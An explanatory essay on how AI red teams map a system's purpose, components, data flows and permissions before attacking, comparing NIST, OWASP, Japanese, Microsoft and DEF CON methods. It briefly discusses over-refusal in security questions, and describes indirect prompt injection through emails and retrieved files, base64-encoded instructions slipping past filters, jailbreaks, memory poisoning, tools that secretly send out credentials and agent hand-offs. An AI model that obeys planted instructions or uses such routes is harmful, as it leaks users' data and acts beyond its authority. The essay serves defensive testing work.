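# How AI red teaming finds vulnerabilities by first mapping a system's purpose, components and data

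## What AI red teaming is and the order in which it proceeds

AI red teaming is structured testing that looks for flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system by acting as an attacker, or as a user who meets a failure. A vulnerability is a weakness that makes an attack or a harmful failure possible. Companies red-team chatbots, coding assistants and search engines before release, and often again later, using their own staff or outside specialists, and then fix the problems they find. In published methods, testers first establish what the system is for, then map its components, data and permissions, and use the map to choose their attacks. Typing clever messages into a chatbot until it misbehaves, which is what many people picture, comes fairly late in the process.

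The term "red teaming" comes from the military. According to TechTarget's *What is AI red teaming?*, a red team in US Cold War exercises simulated an adversary and tried to get past a defending blue team, so that military intelligence could judge a strategy and find its weak points. Computer-security specialists borrowed the term for hackers who simulate attacks on an organisation's technology to find vulnerabilities. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) traces the term's use in AI to both fields.

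The mapping comes instead from threat modelling, a practice in software security. Engineers who model threats first describe what they are building, usually as a diagram of parts and data flows, and only then ask what could go wrong at each point. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation for software security, has applied this practice to AI. *AI security testing*, a chapter of OWASP's online AI Exchange, instructs testers of the more complicated kinds of system to model the threats before running any test.

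Public attention went mostly to the attacking half of red teaming. Attendees at the hacker conference DEF CON attacked language models by writing prompts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, objected that equating red teaming with prompting omits part of what the term meant in cybersecurity. This definition also excludes AI systems that take no text from their users.

### Three definitions

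The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines AI red teaming most broadly. Its glossary entry, *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, describes a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its *What is Red Teaming?* (October 2023) defines the practice as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) defines it as a way to check whether an organisation's safety measures work "in terms of how attackers attack AI systems".

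Only the Japanese definition requires an attacker. NIST's definition also covers flaws that an ordinary user could encounter by accident. The definitions differ less in practice, because the Japan AI Safety Institute wants scenarios to include users who obtain harmful information unintentionally, and it recommends inventing personas of typical users to find such cases.

NIST has narrowed its use of the term "red teaming." In its July 2024 profile for generative AI, NIST said red teamers could include members of the general public who have no technical expertise but bring their own experience to the task. By November 2025, in a pilot evaluation, NIST (2025) used the term only for testers who deliberately try to break an application's guardrails (its rules about what to reveal and what to withhold). It put ordinary use into a separate category, field testing. With a meal-planning chatbot, red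 teamers tried to extract recipes containing forbidden ingredients, while field testers planned a meal.

The pilot's example scores, which go up to 10 for the highest risk, give a small hint of what each group finds. Red teaming produced the higher score for the meal planner and a travel planner. Field testing produced the higher score for a chatbot that had to discuss television series without spoilers, with 4.29 against 3.55. That difference is weak evidence because it came from the testers' own questionnaire answers, and annotators who labelled the dialogues gave the two about the same score. But it fits the case for the broad definition, because people who aren't attacking a system can still run into failures that a team playing only attackers may not look for.

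The definitions also differ on what should be tested. NIST's 2024 profile covers a "model or system", and a separate Frontier Model Forum text on evaluations covers much the same. The Forum's 2023 definition also includes data, infrastructure and applications, and the Japanese guide calls for testing the whole system. South Korea's science ministry and its internet security agency published a guide in July 2026 that, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), defines targets across four layers.

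Microsoft's experience with Bing Chat, which the Frontier Model Forum recounts, suggests why it matters whether red teamers test a model alone or the product built on it. More than 20 specialists first probed GPT-4 without Microsoft's safeguards. Once Bing Chat was taking shape, more than 50 specialists tested the product with its safeguards in weekly rounds. They started with a list of risks from the earlier work on the model and still found new ones. The second team was larger and worked later, so the comparison is imperfect, but Microsoft concluded that many risks depend on the application and that both kinds of testing are necessary.

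### The parts of a system, in one example

An assistant that summarises email is built around a model, a program that has learned from training data how to produce an output from an input. Here the model is a large language model (LLM), which takes in text and produces text. The system that customers use consists of the model and the software, data, permissions and people around it. The company that sells the assistant quite possibly does not own the model. As the Japan AI Safety Institute points out, LLMs often run at another organisation, and the product reaches them through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The supplier may have tested the model very well, but its tests did not cover the mailbox connection, the filters or the permissions, which are the seller's own work.

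The input a model receives is called a prompt. The software combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's request into a single piece of text. In the email assistant, that text also includes the email to be summarized, so the model can treat a sentence in the email as a command. This makes it possible for an attacker to use prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow the attacker's instructions. The injection is direct when the attacker types it into the system, and indirect when it arrives in content the model reads, such as an email or a web page. The victim of an indirect injection is usually the user.

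To improve the summaries, the developer might have the software search the user's old messages and the company's files for related material and send it to the model with the request. This design, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), gives attackers a second way in, because anyone who can edit those files can add text to the model's input. The developer might also give the model tools, which are functions outside the model that do things such as search a calendar or send a message. If the model chooses and carries out actions through tools over several steps, the system is an agent.

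A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass from a less trusted party or component to a more trusted one. A stranger's email crosses one when the software places it in the prompt. A request to send a message crosses another when the mail server accepts it. Testers care about these points because a boundary can fail even when the model behaves well. In OWASP's example from RAG, a search component that fetches a document the user has no right to see fails the test, even if the model then does not use the document.

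How closely testers can examine each part of a system depends on what they know about it. In black-box testing they know nothing about a component's internals, in white-box testing they know them fully, and in grey-box testing they know them partly. Black-box testing is closest to what an outside attacker faces. White-box testing is a harder test of the defences because the team can tailor its attack to them and to the actual system prompt. The Japan AI Safety Institute expects one exercise to mix these approaches. A commercial model behind an API generally allows only black-box testing, but testers can inspect the seller's own plug-ins and any open-source parts. A team can therefore draw a fairly complete map of a system even when it can't see inside the central component.

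### One model in three email products

The same model could be used in three products. In the first, the user pastes a message into a box and gets a summary. In the second, the assistant reads the mailbox by itself every morning. In the third, the assistant also reads the mailbox and can send replies.

For the paste-in box, the damage is mostly limited to a bad summary. Testers would check whether the summary misses a deadline or turns a refusal into an acceptance, and whether pasted text can steer the result. The first two errors can happen without an attacker.

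The assistant that reads the mailbox takes in text from anyone who knows the address, so testers have to send it messages with planted instructions and see whether the summary misleads the user or carries a link the attacker chose. The messages have to go through the real mail route so that the spam filter and other defences apply. Testers would also check whether material from one message leaks into the summary of another.

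Once the assistant can send email, a planted instruction might get it to forward confidential information. OWASP uses this example to explain why testers must adapt stock attacks to the product. Testers also need a different way to detect success, because the assistant may produce a harmless-looking summary after it has already sent the message. OWASP therefore advises checking for downstream effects in preference to scanning the model's output.

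A fixed list of attack prompts sent straight to the model would give much the same results for all three products, because they all use the same model. The products differ in who can reach the model and what it can do in each one.

### From purpose to fixes

Testers first establish the system's purpose, including its users and setting, and map its components and data. They use the map to derive scenarios, which the Japanese guide divides into two levels of detail. In a risk scenario, testers state where in the system a threat may arise and what harm would follow, for example that a stranger's email gets the assistant to disclose private correspondence. In an attack scenario, they plan which entry point and techniques would bring that about, and in which environment they will try it. The tests come next, followed by fixes and a retest to check whether the fixes hold.

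Published methods divide this sequence differently. The Japan AI Safety Institute's method has fifteen steps in three processes: planning and preparation (steps 1 to 5), planning and conducting attacks (6 to 10), and reporting and improvement (11 to 15). The team maps the system in step 3. It obtains system and network diagrams, traces how the model's inputs and outputs connect with other components, and records plug-ins, libraries and existing defences. In steps 4 and 5, it prepares a test environment and agrees whom to alert if something breaks. It returns to the map in step 6, when it writes the risk scenarios. The attacks take place in step 8, where the team tries individual prompts before it attacks the whole system.

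OWASP has two sequences. Its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, has eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. (The attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can put something into the system or take something out.) NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, described the phases in July, when the draft was open for public comment. In its account, testers chart trust boundaries, data flows and guardrails in the mapping phase, then apply lists of known threats to the chart to produce a test plan. The general approach in OWASP's AI Exchange also has eight steps but divides the work differently.

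| Stage | Japan AI Safety Institute, 15 steps | OWASP manual, 8 phases | OWASP AI Exchange, 8 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Step 3, after the decision to proceed and the budget (1–2) | Planning (1) | Objectives and scope (1); use cases (2) |
| Map | Step 3, again at the start of 6 | Reconnaissance (2); attack surface mapping (3) | Understanding the system (2); attack surface (3) |
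| Scenarios | Risk scenarios (6); attack scenarios (7) | Test plan, at the end of mapping (3) | Threats (3); attack scenarios (4) |
| Tests | Attacks, records and wrap-up (8–10) | Exploitation, persistence, impact assessment (4–6) | Test execution (5) |
| Fixes | Analysis, reports, improvement, follow-up (11–15) | Reporting (7); remediation (8) | Risk assessment (6); mitigation (7); retest (8) |

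The rows do not line up perfectly. The Japanese guide assumes that the developer will provide the diagrams, while reconnaissance in the manual also suits a team that has to work some of this out from outside. NeuralTrust mentions inferring which model family a product uses from the way it refuses unsafe requests. A map that testers infer this way will contain more guesses than one they copy from the developer's documents, but it may also reveal errors in those documents.

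Neither of the other sequences has a separate step for persistence. In the persistence phase, testers check whether an attack outlasts a single chat session, for instance by corrupting an agent's memory or tools, and whether it can push the system into actions that should be off limits. There is little to test here for a chatbot that forgets each conversation, but there could be a lot for an agent with a memory.

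Methods also differ in when the team assesses how serious a risk is. In the Japanese sequence, the team estimates likelihood and business damage before attacking, to choose among scenarios, while the AI Exchange lists risk assessment after the tests.

The Japanese guide is dated in its treatment of agents. The Japan AI Safety Institute published version 1.00 in September 2024 and version 1.10, still the latest, in March 2025, after trying the method on a RAG system. In July 2026 the institute revised a companion document, the *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2024), because agents had become common, but that guide covers what to evaluate and does not change the red-teaming procedure. OWASP keeps its general steps for agents but expands the map used in them, so that testers list every agent, tool, data source and trust boundary, along with each route by which outside text gets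 in, including messages between agents.

Despite these differences, mapping the system comes before attacking it in all three sequences. That agreement is weaker support for the order than it might seem, because all three draw on the same tradition of security testing, and following the same practice doesn't show how well it works.

All of the sequences provide for repeated testing. The Japan AI Safety Institute's sequence ends with a follow-up in which the team repeats the red teaming if necessary. In the manual, according to NeuralTrust, successful attacks become automatic tests that developers rerun whenever they change the software. A new round may be due even if nobody has found a fault, and the Japanese guide lists model updates, system prompt edits and new defences among the reasons for one. For example, if an update lets the email assistant send replies, the earlier map of the system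 won't cover outgoing mail.

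## Establishing what the system is for

Testers need to know what a system is for before they can tell a failure from normal behaviour. A new connection can change that purpose, as when an email assistant starts sending replies. Testers have to find out who will use the system, for which tasks and in what setting. They also need to know who else the output affects, because the person harmed may never use the system, such as a patient whose medical record it summarises for a doctor. Testers also need the maker's list of forbidden uses and an agreement, made before any attack, about which results count as failures.

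### Questions, documents and interviews

Many of these questions appear in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which guides organisations that build or use AI. The framework has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The Map function starts with context. Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* breaks this function down into five categories and 18 subcategories.

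*Map*, the part of NIST's accompanying playbook that covers this function, asks organisations to record the system's intended purpose, the types of user and what they expect, the settings where it will be used, the laws and norms that apply, and the possible benefits and harms. They should note whether the system will support a human decision or replace it. They should also set a risk tolerance, the level of risk above which they will not deploy the system, and review "off-label" uses, which are uses outside the stated purpose.

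NIST wrote its MAP guidance for the organisation responsible for the system, which usually wants to deploy it. A completed MAP record gives a red team a good start, but the team should check whether the record is too optimistic. NIST advises organisations to look for hidden incentives that may contribute to harm.

The framework is also under revision. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. A team that takes its questions from the next version may therefore find fewer questions about false or unfair output, though the Japanese guide treats both as essential.

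The Japan AI Safety Institute suggests that testers collect the system's use cases, a description of how it operates, a list of the data it handles, its system prompt and the results of any earlier red teaming by other organisations. The system prompt is especially useful for establishing the system's purpose because developers often use it to state what the model should do and refuse.

The Japan AI Safety Institute also wants the red team to hold brainstorming sessions with the managers who develop and provide the system, experts in the relevant business, and staff from information systems, security and risk management. The security staff can judge how feasible an attack is, while the managers and risk specialists estimate how much it would harm the business. In the institute's worked exercise, the team also described possible attackers, including disgruntled or departing employees and managers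 curious about other departments. The possible victims included personnel and accounting staff, and new employees who depend on the company's documents.

Those sessions could still leave out the people who will use the system or be affected by it. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a digest of NIST's instructions by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), includes research among the people affected and feedback on whether end users understand the output. For example, a developer can explain what an email summary is supposed to contain, but testers would have to ask users whether they still open the original message.

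### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The European Union's AI Act legally defines two of these ideas. A system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions, technical documentation, and sales and promotional materials all count as evidence of it. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose that may result from reasonably predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk must assess the risks of both.

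A red team that follows these definitions has to read the system's advertisements. If a chatbot's instructions rule out medical advice but its sales page shows a parent asking about a child's fever, the team should include medical advice in its tests.

Much foreseeable misuse is ordinary. An employee might paste a contract into an email summariser because it happens to be open, then rely on a summary that omits a clause. The Act deals with attackers, such as someone who plants instructions in an email, mainly through a separate cybersecurity requirement, under which high-risk systems must resist outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change their use, output or performance. A team that considers only "misuse" in the legal sense could easily overlook these attackers.

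### Working back from the harm

Even with a good statement of purpose, testers have far more possible tests than they can run. Microsoft's AI red team had completed more than 80 operations covering over 100 products by October 2024. The first of the eight lessons in its paper, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), is to understand what a system can do and where it will be applied. To choose tests, the team asks what damage could occur in the real world and then works back to how an adversary could cause it. The team thinks this is more likely to produce useful findings than starting from attack techniques, though it bases that judgement on long experience and not on a measured result.

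Bullwinkel and colleagues contrast a model that helps with creative writing with the same model summarising patient records. If the writing assistant drops a detail, the author loses a few seconds, but if the model leaves an allergy out of a patient's summary, a doctor could prescribe a drug to which the patient is allergic. A tester can work backwards from that harm to its possible causes, each of which calls for a different test. The model may have dropped the allergy from a long record, the software may have fetched another patient's file, or someone may have planted an instruction in the record for the model to omit the allergy.

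The team can judge how much a failure would matter from the setting, and it can decide which attacks are worth trying from the model's abilities. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of base64, a standard way of rewriting data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A filter that looks for forbidden words will not find them in the encoded text. A large model may decode the text and follow the malicious instruction in it, whereas a smaller one may not understand the encoding. The researchers call the smaller model "capability constrained" and think that testing it with advanced encodings would probably waste resources. Similarly, a small model with only rudimentary knowledge of biological weapons may not need a test for that risk.

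Useful abilities can also create weaknesses. When Microsoft tested its Phi-3 models, the larger ones generally followed users' instructions better. That made them more helpful, but Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that it may also make models more susceptible to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safety rules.

The base64 argument is sound for a model tested alone, but it may not hold for a whole system. If the surrounding software decodes text before passing it on, or gives the model a tool that runs code, the hidden instruction may still get through. The exemption also no longer applies once the developer replaces the model, and models have improved a great deal since early 2025. Testers can check quickly by asking the model to decode a harmless sentence. A product built on a weak model may still be risky, since an old model could leave an allergy out of a summary at least as often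 as a new one.

### The Japanese staff chatbot

Purpose also determines what counts as a wrong answer. NIST, following the international standard ISO 9000, defines validation as confirmation, through objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements for "a specific intended use or application". An explanation of how to break into a server would be a failure in a homework helper but may be what a security analyst needs.

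The system that the Japan AI Safety Institute used to try out its method is for people who do such work. It is a RAG chatbot that a company's own employees use for security-related tasks, with a database of internal documents behind it. The final report of the exercise, a supplement to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド* (2025), names company know-how and personal information as the assets to protect. It also sets a required level for each of ten aspects of AI safety. Three of them (explainability, data quality and verifiability) fall outside red teaming. These are the other seven:

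| Aspect | Required level | Reason in the report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic output | High | Staff need some harmful information, such as hacking methods, but the chatbot must withhold what their work does not require |
| Misinformation | High | A false answer used at work could lead to a security incident at a customer |
| Security | High | The database holds company secrets, and staff use the answers in their work |
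| Privacy | Medium | Company rules allow ordinary personal data in the database but ban sensitive kinds |
| Robustness | Medium | Unexpected input should not upset the chatbot, but its output does not go directly to customers |
| Fairness and inclusion | Low | Staff use the chatbot to gather internal information, and its output does not go directly to customers |
| High-risk and unintended use | Low | The purpose is not high-risk, and misuse would have little effect because the output does not go directly to customers |

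The level for toxic output makes good use of the system's purpose. The chatbot has to answer questions about hacking that a public chatbot might refuse, but still withhold pornography and information about weapons of mass destruction. If testers counted every answer about hacking as a failure, they would report many answers that the company wants the chatbot to give.

The low level for unintended use is much harder to accept. This chatbot can explain hacking methods and search company secrets, and employees are best placed to abuse both. The team's own worksheet, which the Japan AI Safety Institute reproduces, lists disgruntled employees among the possible attackers. Those employees could misuse the chatbot even though customers never see its output.

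The lack of direct contact with customers is also a weak reason for the team's lower robustness and fairness levels. The team rated misinformation high because a false answer could pass through an employee's work and harm a customer, and unstable or biased answers could harm customers the same way. A wrong firewall setting would probably do a customer more damage than a slanted summary, so some difference in levels may be defensible, but the team's stated reason does not justify it.

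The medium level for privacy depends on employees following the rule about what they may upload. However, the team assumed in its test that someone had filed a confidential document in the database by mistake, and the chatbot treated that document much like any other. Sensitive personal data could enter the database through the same kind of mistake.

These levels affected what the team tested. When it chose among its seven risk scenarios, it greyed out both low-rated aspects as lower priorities, although the Japan AI Safety Institute says in the main guide that scenarios must address all seven aspects. One scenario still touched on fairness by mentioning discriminatory remarks. A high rating did not guarantee a full test. The institute notes in the final report that the team never checked whether the chatbot's answers were true, despite rating misinformation high.

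The institute offers the levels as an example and expects each organisation to set its own. For this chatbot, unintended use should probably be rated at least medium. The team did recognise that the levels could go out of date, warning that harmful output would matter more if the company later passed the chatbot's answers to other software.

### Judging a model against its documentation

A red team inside a company can ask colleagues what a product is for, but outsiders depend on what the maker has published. This dependence caused several arguments at DEF CON in August 2024. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest there in which hackers looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A second model, WildGuard, screened requests and answers for harm.

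The organisers defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope of the model design". They had to state that intent first, so they wrote a model card, a document that describes a model's uses and measured performance. They deliberately made claims that no model could meet. According to the card, OLMo supported all common uses of a language model, while WildGuard prohibited harmful ones. Participants had to show that a flaw was significant, supported by evidence and inconsistent with the documentation. A panel that included members of OLMo's safety programme judged the reports.

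Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports, and the panel paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money. The disputes are more informative than these numbers, which are a poor measure of how safe OLMo was because its model card contained a promise that was impossible to keep.

The most common one was about evidence. In ordinary computer security, one working exploit proves that a vulnerability exists. A language model's answers vary, and it always fails some of the time, so one bad answer does not disprove a claim that its filter generally works. The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review, often because they demonstrated a single known kind of failure. It then introduced $50 awards for interesting single prompts and kept $500 awards for systematic failures. Hackers could mass-produce jailbreaks, so the panel stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the first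 day. One security engineer objected to the panel's standards at both stages, but later demonstrated more general failures and earned $2,350.

The panel also had trouble deciding what was harmful. Some answers were harmful only if the user had bad intentions, and refusing might have been wrong if the user had a legitimate reason to ask. Differences in law and custom made this harder, because material that is taboo in one culture may be acceptable in another.

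Another participant, who had a background in policy research, took the card's broad promise literally and asked OLMo for legal advice. OLMo readily gave it, and some of it was wrong or invented. The Allen Institute had already ruled out this use in a separate document that the contestants did not have. The panel accepted the finding and changed the card to exclude legal advice. McGregor and colleagues connect the case to two real incidents in which chatbots made up case law, though nobody had attacked them, and lawyers included it in court filings.

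The new wording may warn a careful user, but it left the model just as willing to give legal advice. Judging a system only by its documented intent has a serious weakness, because a developer can remove a flaw from the record by narrowing the stated purpose. McGregor and colleagues contrast two ways of writing that purpose. A denylist permits every use except those found to be unsafe, while an allowlist permits only the uses it names. They expect the best solution to combine the two. An allowlist would be easier to red-team, because the developer could reasonably be asked for evidence that each listed use is safe, while testers working from a denylist have to discover the unsafe uses themselves.

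The documentation also did not describe the product that the hackers were using. While processing reports, the panel discovered that the organisers had connected WildGuard in a more permissive way than expected. When WildGuard detected a problem, the software prompted OLMo to answer again with added instructions to refuse. A stricter design would have inserted a fixed refusal. This setup made jailbreaks easier, and participants could not see it. Accurate documents about a model and a filter may still leave out how the two work together.

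### When a refusal is the failure

Scale AI, which tests models for AI developers and other clients, has a method for the kind of request that troubled the DEF CON panel, where the harm depends on the user's reasons. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, point out that defenders and criminals need the same tools. A security team, for example, may use a port scanner to find a network's open entry points so it can close them. A model that refuses all such requests turns away the developers, students and defenders who, according to Scale, make most of them.

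Graders at Scale give each conversation two scores. They first judge how harmful the request is, using only the user's words, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious in hindsight. Then they judge how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to do. Working code brings the user closer than an explanation does, because the user still has to find a target but no longer has to write the code.

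The two scores together determine how serious a finding is. If a model supplies a working scanner, Scale rates the finding medium when the user wanted to check their own code and critical when the user named a target. Graders also write four versions of one topic and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises, which helps them catch a model that refuses too much.

In September 2026, Scale ran 1,849 human-written prompts against six models. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Another language model graded the answers, marking a violation when an answer was both geared toward attack and specific enough to act on. The worst model, whose weights are free to download, produced violations on 44% of prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two were below 1%.

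Those violation rates measure only half of what Scale says a good model should do. A model that refused every request would score 0%, so a rate below 1% could reflect good judgement or excessive caution. Each prompt was also a single message, although Oathout and colleagues recommend testing models as coding agents because attackers use them that way.

Scale's method largely ignores the user's state of mind. Graders score what a request asks for, regardless of any cover story, including a claim to be a penetration tester (someone organisations hire to attack their systems). That seems sensible for a public chatbot, which cannot check the claim. It would suit the Japanese company less well, because its chatbot serves employees who do security work, and penetration testers routinely have named targets. The company would need to move the line between legitimate and harmful requests before using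 the same grading scale.

### Attackers with other purposes

One objection to planning an attack around a system's intended use is that attackers don't care what the system is for. The DEF CON contest gives this objection some support, because most reports concerned ways round the safety filter even though the model card made claims about every common use of OLMo. NIST also expects people to repurpose and misuse widely deployed tools "regardless of intentions".

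A system's intended use largely determines what an attacker can reach, because attackers depend on the access the developer granted for that use, even if their own goal is different. An email assistant has to read strangers' messages, so an attacker can plant instructions in one. The Japanese chatbot can reveal company secrets because employees need to search them.

The objection is stronger when a team uses purpose to rule tests out, as the Japanese team partly did with unintended use. Purpose can help decide what to test first, but testers should drop an attack altogether only if something would also stop an attacker from using it, such as the model being unable to read the encoding. The Japanese team had such a reason for skipping a scenario about users getting round document permissions. The chatbot's environment did not manage access rights, so there were no permissions to get round.

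## Drawing the system: components, data flows and permissions

Testers use the system map to record facts such as the Japanese chatbot's lack of document permissions. Part of the map is a diagram and the rest is lists.

### What goes on the map

The Japan AI Safety Institute has testers obtain a system diagram, which shows the programs and databases, and a network diagram, which shows the machines and their connections. Testers use the diagrams to find out whether someone who controls the model's output could then attack the whole system.

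One product may contain several models. In a RAG system, one model might turn the user's question into a search query, another write the answer, and a third check the answer for harmful content. The institute wants each model listed separately by function. The distinction matters because an instruction hidden in a document will reach the model that writes the answer, but probably not the one that writes the query, which finishes before the search begins.

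The rest of the inventory covers application code, plug-ins and libraries with their versions, the databases and websites the model draws on, the system prompt, and settings such as limits on the number of requests. Testers also ask whether the developer trains the model on users' conversations. If so, any user can add to the training data, a connection that a diagram of the running product could easily omit. NVIDIA's red team defines the system more broadly and includes the store of training data and any system that uses the model's output to make a decision.

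Defences go on the map according to where they act:

- Before the model, software may block forbidden words, compare a prompt with a database of known attacks, or have another model screen it. It may also keep the system prompt separate from the user's text.
- Inside the model, the defence is mostly training, for example on people's ratings of its answers.
- After the model, a filter may block an answer, or software may check for a hidden marker that indicates whether the model finished normally.

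A filter's position matters because one that checks only what the user types will not stop an instruction in a retrieved file. Testers also shouldn't draw filters as trust boundaries. Brauchler (2025), of the security firm NCC Group, told the Black Hat conference that guardrails "are not security boundaries", because they are statistical measures. A filter that stops most attacks still lets some through, so the data that passes through it remains untrusted.

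Developers' documents may describe a tidier system than the one customers use. In its guidance on threat modelling for AI, Microsoft tells teams to work from the system "as it truly operates", including how the software assembles prompts and where a person must approve an action.

### The data-flow diagram

Software engineers usually draw the moving parts as a data-flow diagram. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* lists five kinds of element:

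- A process receives, changes or redirects data. A web service is one.
- A data store holds data, permanently or for a while.
- An external entity is a person, program or store outside the developer's direct control, such as a user or another company's API.
- A data flow is a movement of data between any of these.
- Trust boundaries, which the flows cross, complete the diagram.

By this definition, a rented model is an external entity, even though the whole product depends on it.

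Teaching notes from Edinburgh Napier University add the rule that every data flow must start or end at a process. The rule is useful for AI systems because people tend to say that "the model reads the files", which leaves out the program that selects a file, cuts it into passages and puts them in the prompt. Whoever draws the diagram has to name that program, and a developer could add a check there.

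The diagram can be a table. Microsoft's *Visualize risk* records each flow as a row that lists the two elements, the data that passes between them and any boundary the data crosses.

### An email assistant, drawn in words

Suppose a company gives its employees an assistant that summarises new mail, answers questions from old messages and company files, and can send replies. The company rents the model through an API, and its own application builds the prompts and acts on the model's output. In the table below, "text in" marks each flow that can carry outside text to the model, and "action" marks each flow where the model's output makes something happen.

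| From | To | What passes | Boundary crossed | Mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside sender | Mail server, then mailbox | Email and attachments | Internet to company | |
| Employee | Application | Request, perhaps with pasted text | User to application | |
| Application | Model | Request, to be turned into a search query | Company to supplier | Text in |
| Model | Application, then search component | Search query | Supplier to company | Action |
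| Mailbox and file index | Search component, then application | New email, old messages, passages from files | Stored content to prompt | |
| Application | Model | System prompt, request and everything the search found | Company to supplier | Text in |
| Model | Application | An answer, or a request to send a reply | Supplier to company | |
| Application | Employee | The answer, with any links | Application to user | Action |
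| Application | Mail server, then recipient | The reply | Company to internet | Action |
| Mail server | Application, then model | Report that delivery succeeded or failed | Internet to company, then company to supplier | Text in |

Some of the outside text is easy to miss. An attacker could send a message in March that does nothing until June, when an employee asks a question and the search fetches it. When an email bounces, the recipient's server may have written part of the error message in the delivery report, so whoever runs that server can get words into the prompt.

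Showing an answer to the employee counts as an action because the application may turn the model's text into a working link or load an image from an address the model wrote.

Testers look for routes that lead from outside text to an action. Here a stranger's email can pass through the mailbox, the prompt and the model and result in a reply, even though the employee asked only for a summary. The application combines the company's instructions with the stranger's words when it assembles the prompt. Microsoft calls this step "a first-class security boundary". It thinks AI systems are more likely to fail in the gaps between components than at their most obvious boundaries, and it makes the same point in its design guidance. Neither document gives a count of failures to support this, but the email route is a plausible example because every program along it could be working as designed.

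### Whose authority each tool uses

The diagram should note the permissions behind each action. The assistant might send a reply using the employee's login or a service account, which is an identity that belongs to the software. An attacker who takes over an assistant with the employee's login can do whatever that employee can do by email. If the assistant instead uses a service account that can send mail for everyone in the company, the attacker might be able to write as the finance director.

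A search component whose account can open every file will return the salary list to a junior employee unless it separately checks what that employee may see. The Japan AI Safety Institute asks testers to record the privileges of each plug-in and library because excessive privileges leave the system highly vulnerable to manipulation. Before they attack anything, testers can compare those privileges with the system's purpose and report mismatches, such as a summariser that has permission to delete mail.

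The map should also show how the system enforces approval. A model can disregard a line in the system prompt telling it to ask before sending an email. A mail tool that does not send until the employee presses a button is a much stronger safeguard, although employees may press the button without reading the email.

Permissions matter most where software executes the model's output. A bad sentence in a summary misleads a reader, but if the application passes the model's text to a database as a query, the text could change or delete records. If the application passes the text to a command line, the computer will run it. NVIDIA gives the example of developers who put a model's output straight into functions that run text as Python code.

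Microsoft (2026) found a route of this kind in Semantic Kernel, its own toolkit for building agents. A single prompt could make the agent start a program on its host computer. The researchers demonstrated this by launching the calculator, a common and harmless test. The agent had interpreted the request, chosen a tool and passed parameters into code, as its developers had built it to do. A filter for offensive or dangerous language could easily miss such an attack, because the parameters need not look harmful.

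*Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) helps with deciding which flows to examine first. It reports that text inserted into a prompt carried through in 87.5% of cases where the model was writing commands and 85.2% where it was writing code, but in only 20% of the 20 cases where it was making a yes-or-no decision. The lower rate makes sense because a one-word answer leaves an attacker little room, but such a flow can still do harm if a "yes" releases a payment.

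If a map leaves out the model, a route from user input through the model to a database can look like an ordinary software bug. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes a code scanner called TITO that flagged a database query as an injection risk. The scanner did not detect that the query's parameters came from a model's tool call, or that the user input that led to the call had crossed three trust boundaries unchecked.

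### What agents add

The email assistant does one job per request, but an agent may take many steps, and the result of each can change what it does next. *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) argues that traditional threat modeling methods miss attacks that move from data through the model's reasoning to tools, stored state and other agents. Slides from Troopers (2026), a security conference, divide an agent system into zones, including inputs, tool execution, memory and messages between agents, and treat every hand-off between zones as a trust boundary. According to the slides, a diagram that shows components without these boundaries is inadequate.

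A map of the system should list who can write to its memory, who reads from it and how long entries last. Memory can also connect tools that look unrelated. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with one tool that fetches news and another that saves the user's preferences to a server. The news tool stores its access token (a kind of password) in memory that both tools share. The preferences tool then sends everything in that memory, including the token, to its server. Testers who examined either tool alone would probably find nothing wrong.

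The tool list may be misleading. A model chooses tools by reading their descriptions, without seeing their code. In another example from Santra and colleagues, a weather tool returns a forecast as described but also reads a file of credentials and sends it out. The studies they cite found that descriptions and code disagreed for 10% to 13% of tools offered through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. Most of those disagreements may not be malicious, but testers should record what the code does wherever they can read it.

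Agents can also gain abilities from one another. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research agent that can search the web but has no email tool. It can hand its work to an operations agent that has one, and the two share a memory. Testers who listed only the research agent's tools would conclude that a malicious web page could not cause an email to be sent. If they map the hand-off too, they can see that it could, and that the safeguard against this is the approval step on the email tool.

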